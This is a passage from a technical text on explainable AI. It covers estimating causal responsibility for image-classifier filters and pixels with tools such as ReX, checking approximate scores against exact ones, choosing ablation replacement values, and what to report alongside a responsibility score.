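I don't think it counts against responsibility as a measure of how close a prediction is to flipping. The size of an effect does affect the score, since a filter with a large effect needs fewer others to flip the label. In a layer where contributions add up and there is one rival class, a filter with a larger contribution never scores lower than a weaker one. If the smallest subset-minimal set containing the weaker filter doesn't already include the stronger one, the stronger can replace the weaker. The new set still flips the label, and it needs the stronger filter to do so, because the remaining filters didn't flip the label before. With several rival classes this ordering can fail, as the dalmatian example showed.

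Averaging also loses information that responsibility keeps. Each of the fifty partners of h has a Shapley value of 1/2,550, which looks negligible, but the label would flip if that partner and h both failed, and an engineer worried about double faults needs to know this. To show the size of the effect as well, one can report the fall in the lead next to the responsibility, which takes one more evaluation per filter.

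### ReX

ReX is the program that Chockler and colleagues built to approximate responsibility for pixels. It never scores pixels directly at first. It starts with large regions and refines the ones that matter:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on the combinations of masked rectangles. For each rectangle, find the smallest contingency among the other three and compute the responsibility from it.
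3. Take the smallest combination of visible rectangles that keeps the label, and split its members into four again. While refining one rectangle, leave the others in the combination visible.
4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting splits, spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and add up the results.
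6. Put pixels back on a masked image, highest total first, until the original label returns.

The responsibilities in step 2 are exact for the four rectangles. The method is approximate because it treats whole rectangles as units and refines only some of them.

The number of evaluations is at most proportional to 2^s · n · N, where s is the number of parts in each split, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting splits, so it grows linearly with image size. In practice it is far below this bound. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs seven rounds of splitting to reach rectangles smaller than 10 pixels, and if each round refines one rectangle, 20 starts take about 2,100 evaluations. ReX took about 4 seconds per image to produce its map on one graphics processor, or 6 seconds with step 6 included.

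Chockler and colleagues also applied step 6 to the rankings from other methods and compared how much of the image each ranking needed to restore the label. The table gives the averages on ImageNet. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of masking image segments, RISE averages over random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% |
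| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% |

ReX comes out ahead on both networks, though the contest suits it, since finding small sufficient sets is what it was designed for.

Its 2021 predecessor, CET, was designed for partly hidden objects, whose visible evidence lies in separate pieces. Chockler and colleagues ran it with 50 starting splits and stopped refining at a tenth of the image's width or height. They placed patches over objects in ImageNet photographs, and more than 60% of CET's explanations avoided the patch entirely, almost 20 percentage points more than RISE's. On ordinary photographs with a small red panda added, CET located the panda in 72.3% of cases, compared with 76.7% for DeepCover, an older tool that ranks pixels using statistics borrowed from software debugging.

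None of these tests compares the approximate responsibilities with exact ones. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) makes this comparison for B-ReX, a version of ReX for tabular data. The paper gives a linear-time method for computing exact responsibility in formulas that use each variable only once, such as the condition "C and (A or B)" in the four-filter layer. On random 10-valued formulas, B-ReX's scores had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.072 from the exact ones, where 0 means a perfect match. This is encouraging for small problems, but the error could be much larger in a layer of 512 filters.

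### Filters have no neighbours

ReX relies on important pixels lying in important regions. Chockler and colleagues find that this holds in practice, because neighbouring pixels tend to show parts of the same object. Neighbouring filters in a layer are not related in this way. The 17th filter is no more like the 18th than like the 400th, and retraining the network could change their order.

One could still split 512 filters at random into four groups of 128. Refining every group down to single filters would take about 2,000 evaluations per starting split, or 41,000 for 20 splits, which would run in four seconds. But three filters that matter together would land in the same group only once in 16 splits on average. Usually they would be in different groups, and each group would also hold other filters that the prediction needs. All four groups could then easily have the same responsibility,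 and ReX would stop refining without identifying which filters matter.

Grouping similar filters might restore some of the advantage. A program could run the network on a few thousand images, record which channels are active in the same places, and group the corresponding filters. Five filters that all respond to a dog's ear would probably share a group, so removing that group would reveal that they back each other up. With 32 groups of 16 filters, testing each group takes 32 evaluations, and deletion can then shrink any group whose removal flips the label.

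Grouping by similarity would work less well for filters that detect different things but must be removed together to flip the label. If either the ears or the spots are enough to keep the label, the flipping set has to include the filters for both, but grouping by similarity puts them in separate groups. The program would then have to remove groups in pairs, of which there are 496, or in triples, of which there are 4,960. Random orders need no grouping, and the sets they find can be used to check whether a proposed grouping misses anything.

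## How far an approximate score can be trusted

An approximate responsibility score can be wrong because the search missed a smaller set, because it drew too few samples, or because the removals were misleading. In the earlier example, greedy addition misses the pair {A, B} and returns {P, Q, R, S} every time it is run. A random order finds the pair 40% of the time, so five orders all miss it with a probability of about 8%, and more orders make a miss less likely. Even a complete search would not correct an error caused by the removals. If zeroing a channel puts the network in a state that no image produces, the label may flip for reasons unrelated to what the filter normally does.

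Comparing approximate scores with exact ones on small problems reveals errors from search and sampling, but not errors from removing filters, because the exact scores rely on the same removals.

### Formulas with known scores

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* tests B-ReX with a comparison of this kind. It uses random true-or-false formulas with 3 to 10 variables, with ten formulas of each size. One family contains only "and" and "or", which makes the formulas monotone. The other also allows "not" and "exclusive or" (true when exactly one side is true). A small neural network learned each formula perfectly. Every network has 12 inputs, so two to nine are irrelevant, and the tools scored all 12 for each of the 4,096 possible combinations of input values.

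If each variable appears only once in a formula, two passes give the exact scores:

1. Work up from the variables. For each part of the formula, count the fewest variables that must change to change that part's value.
2. Work down from the top, starting with a count of 0. Where changing one part is enough, pass the count to that part as it is. Where both parts must change, pass each one the count plus the other part's number from step 1. A variable that receives the count k scores 1/(1 + k).

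When A, B and C are all true in "C and (A or B)", changing C alone makes the formula false, so C needs 0 other changes and scores 1. A and B must change together to make it false, so each needs 1 other change and scores 1/2. For other formulas, the program checks every row of the truth table.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far a tool's scores are from the exact ones. It compares shares of a total, so it applies to scores rescaled to add up to 1. If p(i) is variable i's exact share, q(i) the tool's estimate and m(i) the average of the two, the divergence is

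**½ · the sum over i of p(i) · ln(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ · the sum over i of q(i) · ln(q(i)/m(i))**.

In the four-filter layer, the exact shares are 1/2 for C and 1/4 each for A and B. Removing filters one at a time would give C the whole total, a divergence of 0.22, where 0.69 is the maximum. The average results for the formulas were:

| Method | "And" and "or" only, 3 variables | "And" and "or" only, 10 variables | All operators, 3 variables | All operators, 10 variables |
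|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients (slopes averaged along a path) | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Saliency (slope at one point) | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

B-ReX came closest in every column, but its developers also designed the test. Its error more than tripled between 3 and 10 variables. Some of the error may come from how B-ReX removes a variable, since it marks the variable as "unassigned" while the exact scores depend on switching it between true and false.

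Shapley values measure something other than responsibility, so the comparison is a little unfair. Even the exact Shapley values for the four-filter layer have a divergence of 0.014 from the responsibilities.

The divergence can also be low when the scores are seriously wrong. If a search returned sets twice as large as necessary for every filter, it would halve every score, and the divergence would be zero. Elimelech and colleagues' ranking of obstacles showed that errors of this size occur. A test for filters should therefore compare set sizes directly.

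### The same test for filters

A group of 20 filters is small enough to check completely, and the test would run as follows:

1. Choose 20 filters from one layer whose joint removal flips the label. Include some with no single-filter effect, so that the group may contain backups.
2. Run the network with every subset of the 20 removed and record the label. This takes about 1.05 million evaluations, or 105 seconds per image.
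3. Work out each filter's exact score from the recorded labels.
4. Run the approximate methods on the same 20 filters, with the same number of evaluations for each.
5. Compare the size of the smallest set that each method finds with the true minimum, and compare the order of its scores with the exact order. Many filters will have equal scores, so the rank correlation must allow for ties.

A hundred images would take about three hours. Deletion and the solver loop both depend on images being monotone for these filters, and the recorded labels would also show how often that holds.

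A filter's exact score in the group is a lower bound on its score in the whole layer. Whether a flipping set is subset-minimal depends only on its own subsets, so a subset-minimal set in the group is also subset-minimal in the layer. A filter can score higher in the layer if it belongs to a smaller such set that includes filters outside the group.

However, a method that does well on 20 filters may do badly on 512. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in searches for small sets of simulated neurons that can perform a task without the rest. On artificial problems with 10 elements, removing one element at a time found the true minimum in all 21 runs, while removing whole groups missed it in 11. On a network of 40 neurons, with a limit of 480 evaluations, removing one neuron at a time left 24 neurons on average, while removing groups left 6.7.

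Tests on a full layer avoid this problem. In VGG16's last layer, the 37-minute sweep through triples finds every filter with a score of 1/3 or more, and we can count how many of them a faster method also finds. In ResNet-50's last layer, sorting gives the smallest flipping set among 2,048 filters. But contributions add up there, so we can't use that layer to test how well a method handles backups.

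The comparisons with exact answers described so far all use problems much smaller than scoring the filters of a large convolutional network, so they don't show how accurate an approximate score is at that size.

Without exact scores, repeating a randomised search at least shows how much its result varies. Mahdavi and colleagues ran a splitting search seven times on a simulator of a walking fly with 4,604 neurons. Five runs ended with 148 neurons, the size of a circuit that other researchers had published. The other two stopped at 319 and 4,046 after using only 152 and 89 of the 400 evaluations allowed, so a higher limit wouldn't have helped.

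If 100 runs with random orders find no smaller set, the chance that a single random order finds one is at most 3%, with 95% confidence.

### Choosing a replacement value

Training adjusts a network's later layers to the values that each channel usually takes. If a channel is active on nearly every image, setting it to zero gives those layers a combination of inputs that they never receive in normal use. Researchers have tried several replacements:

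- Zero is the simplest choice.
- The mean over many images is a more typical value, but it erases the pattern of high and low values within the channel.
- A resampled channel comes from another image chosen at random. The channel itself is realistic, but it may not fit the others. The label can also change from draw to draw, so one test of a set takes many evaluations. With 100 draws per set, the sweep through pairs in VGG16's last layer takes 22 minutes instead of 13 seconds.
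- An optimised constant is a value fitted so that the network's predictions change as little as possible on average.

The choice can change which sets flip the label, even in a layer where contributions are added together. Suppose that in a two-class network, the predicted class's lead over the other is the sum of the contributions from three filters, A, B and C, minus 9. For this image, the lead is 6. Each contribution is the filter's weight times its value. B and C are rarely active, so their means round to 0.

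| Filter | Weight | Value on this image | Mean over many images | Fall in the lead with zero | Fall in the lead with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With zero as the replacement, removing A flips the label, so A has responsibility 1. B and C each have responsibility 1/2, because removing both also flips the label. With the mean as the replacement, {B, C} is the only subset-minimal flipping set, and A's responsibility drops to 0. Both sets of scores are exact, but the zero scores describe a network without A, while the mean scores describe one in which A is as active as usual.

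*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information that can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all of the component's information about it, so the best constant deletes as much as zero does, and any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. The best constant also does at least as well as a resampled value, because a random replacement does only as well as the average of the values it draws.

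They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The table shows how the replacements compared for single components. The last column compares each ranking of components with one from a reference method, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names.

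| Replacement | Damage from the optimised constant, as a share of this replacement's damage (median) | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resampled value | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.91 |

Li and Janson's argument implies that 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component is spoofing. The figure could be quite different for convolutional filters. After a ReLU, many channels are already zero over much of the image, so later layers more often receive zeros as input.

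Optimised constants are also awkward for finding flipping sets, because the best constants depend on which other components are missing. Li and Janson consider it infeasible to refit them for every candidate circuit, so a search over filter sets would have to fix one constant per filter in advance. The constants also have to be fitted on many images, because with only one image the best replacement for a channel is its own values, which removes nothing.

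For image networks, there is evidence from masking pixels. Chanchal and colleagues used ReX to find minimal sufficient sets on 150 images from each of three datasets. They compared four masking values with their own method, ConvAD, which doesn't need one. ConvAD tracks the masked region through the layers and sets to zero the activations that depend only on masked pixels. The average share of the image in each set, for ImageNet photographs, was:

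| Masking | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | EfficientNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.9% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Average value | 3.5% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Lowest value | 5.8% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| Highest value | 7.0% | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| ConvAD | 7.1% | 7.7% | 16.3% |

On ResNet-50, changing the masking value from zero to the highest value more than doubled the size of the filter sets. Sufficient responsibilities would change by a similar factor. No masking value was consistently best across networks and datasets.

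A small set can also be misleading. For one photograph of an ibex, all four masking values gave sets that kept the label "ibex" on EfficientNet-V2 without including any part of the animal, while ConvAD's set included part of it. ConvAD's sets also generally kept the label more often when Chanchal and colleagues pasted them onto plain backgrounds. But on backgrounds taken from other photographs, they kept it in only about 20% of tests when they had to preserve at least 90% of the original confidence.

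ConvAD doesn't solve the problem for filters, because it also replaces activations with zero. It has some leakage as well, since a filter's window at the edge of the masked region covers both masked and visible pixels. A practical check is to repeat the filter search with two or three replacement values and see which scores stay the same.

The pixels in the sets also changed with the masking value. On ResNet-50, sets from different masking values had an average Dice score of 0.50, which means that two sets of equal size would share half their pixels. Some of that difference may be unrelated to masking, because ReX starts from random splits and an image can have several minimal sets.

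### Several smallest sets

Suppose 30 filters each contribute 1 point to the lead, and the label flips once the lead has fallen by 3. Any three of them form a smallest flipping set, so there are 4,060 such sets and all 30 filters have responsibility 1/3. If two searches each returned one of these sets at random, the two sets would have no filter in common 72% of the time, although both would be correct.

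A filter can have several smallest sets, so comparing a search's result with one reference set would count many correct answers as failures. A better test checks whether the set found flips the label, whether it is subset-minimal, and how its size compares with the smallest known. Comparing scores avoids this problem, because a filter's responsibility is the same whichever of its smallest sets the search finds.

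The fly simulator has alternative sets of this kind. Of the 148 neurons in the published circuit, 145 are the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, which every search had to keep. The other three are neurons 277, 617 and 1167. Three of the five successful runs kept these, but the other two kept neuron 86 instead of 1167.

Whether neuron 86 is an acceptable substitute depends on how large a drop in the walking score is allowed. Mahdavi and colleagues retested the sets on 32 random simulator settings that the search hadn't used. The set with neuron 86 lowered the score by 0.078 on average, which is above a limit of 0.05 but within a limit of 0.10. At the 0.10 limit, they found at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons. For filters, a stricter flip test can similarly rule out some of the alternative sets.

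The usual measures of overlap can also overstate how similar two circuits are. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared elements by the number of distinct ones. For the circuits with neurons 86 and 1167, it is 147/149, or 99%. Leaving out the 145 neurons that every search had to keep reduces it to 2/4, or 50%. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that overlap with a single reference circuit isn't a valid main test of success.

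### What to report with a score

Mahdavi and colleagues describe their set sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal". Removing any of the three extra neurons from the published circuit stops the simulated walking, so no smaller set that keeps the other 145 works within that circuit. But they acknowledge that they didn't test every set of 146 or 147 neurons in the full simulator.

Their experiments also show why a report should state the search budget. In a model of a fly's nerve cord with 2,488 neurons, an early version of their search removed just one neuron at every tolerance. It was limited to 150 evaluations, and testing each removable neuron once would have taken 2,416. A version that removed neurons in larger groups, with a budget of 400 evaluations, removed 276 at the loosest tolerance. But random removals of the same size did about as much damage, so the result was no evidence of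 a special circuit. The same comparison is useful for filters, because a set of seven that flips the label isn't very informative if many random sets of seven also flip it.

A responsibility score for a filter should come with the following details:

- the replacement value, and the images used to calculate it if it is a mean or a fitted constant;
- the flip test, such as a change in the top class or a fall below a certain probability;
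- the search method, the number of evaluations, and how many runs reached the best size;
- the smallest flipping set found, and whether the researchers tested all its subsets;
- any proven lower bound on the size of a flipping set, and how they proved it.

The flip test deserves as much attention as the replacement value. In Chanchal and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-50 and zero masking, sets covered 2.9% of the image when they only had to preserve the label and 11.0% when they also had to preserve 90% of the original confidence.

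Suppose a researcher replaces channels in VGG16's last layer with zero and counts any change in the top class as a flip. Greedy addition finds a flipping set of seven filters after 3,563 evaluations, and testing all its subsets confirms that it is subset-minimal. A complete sweep of every set of up to three filters takes 22.4 million evaluations and finds no flipping set. The highest responsibility in the layer is therefore between 1/7 and 1/4. Without the sweep, the upper bound would be 1/2, because greedy addition tests every filter on its own but not every pair.
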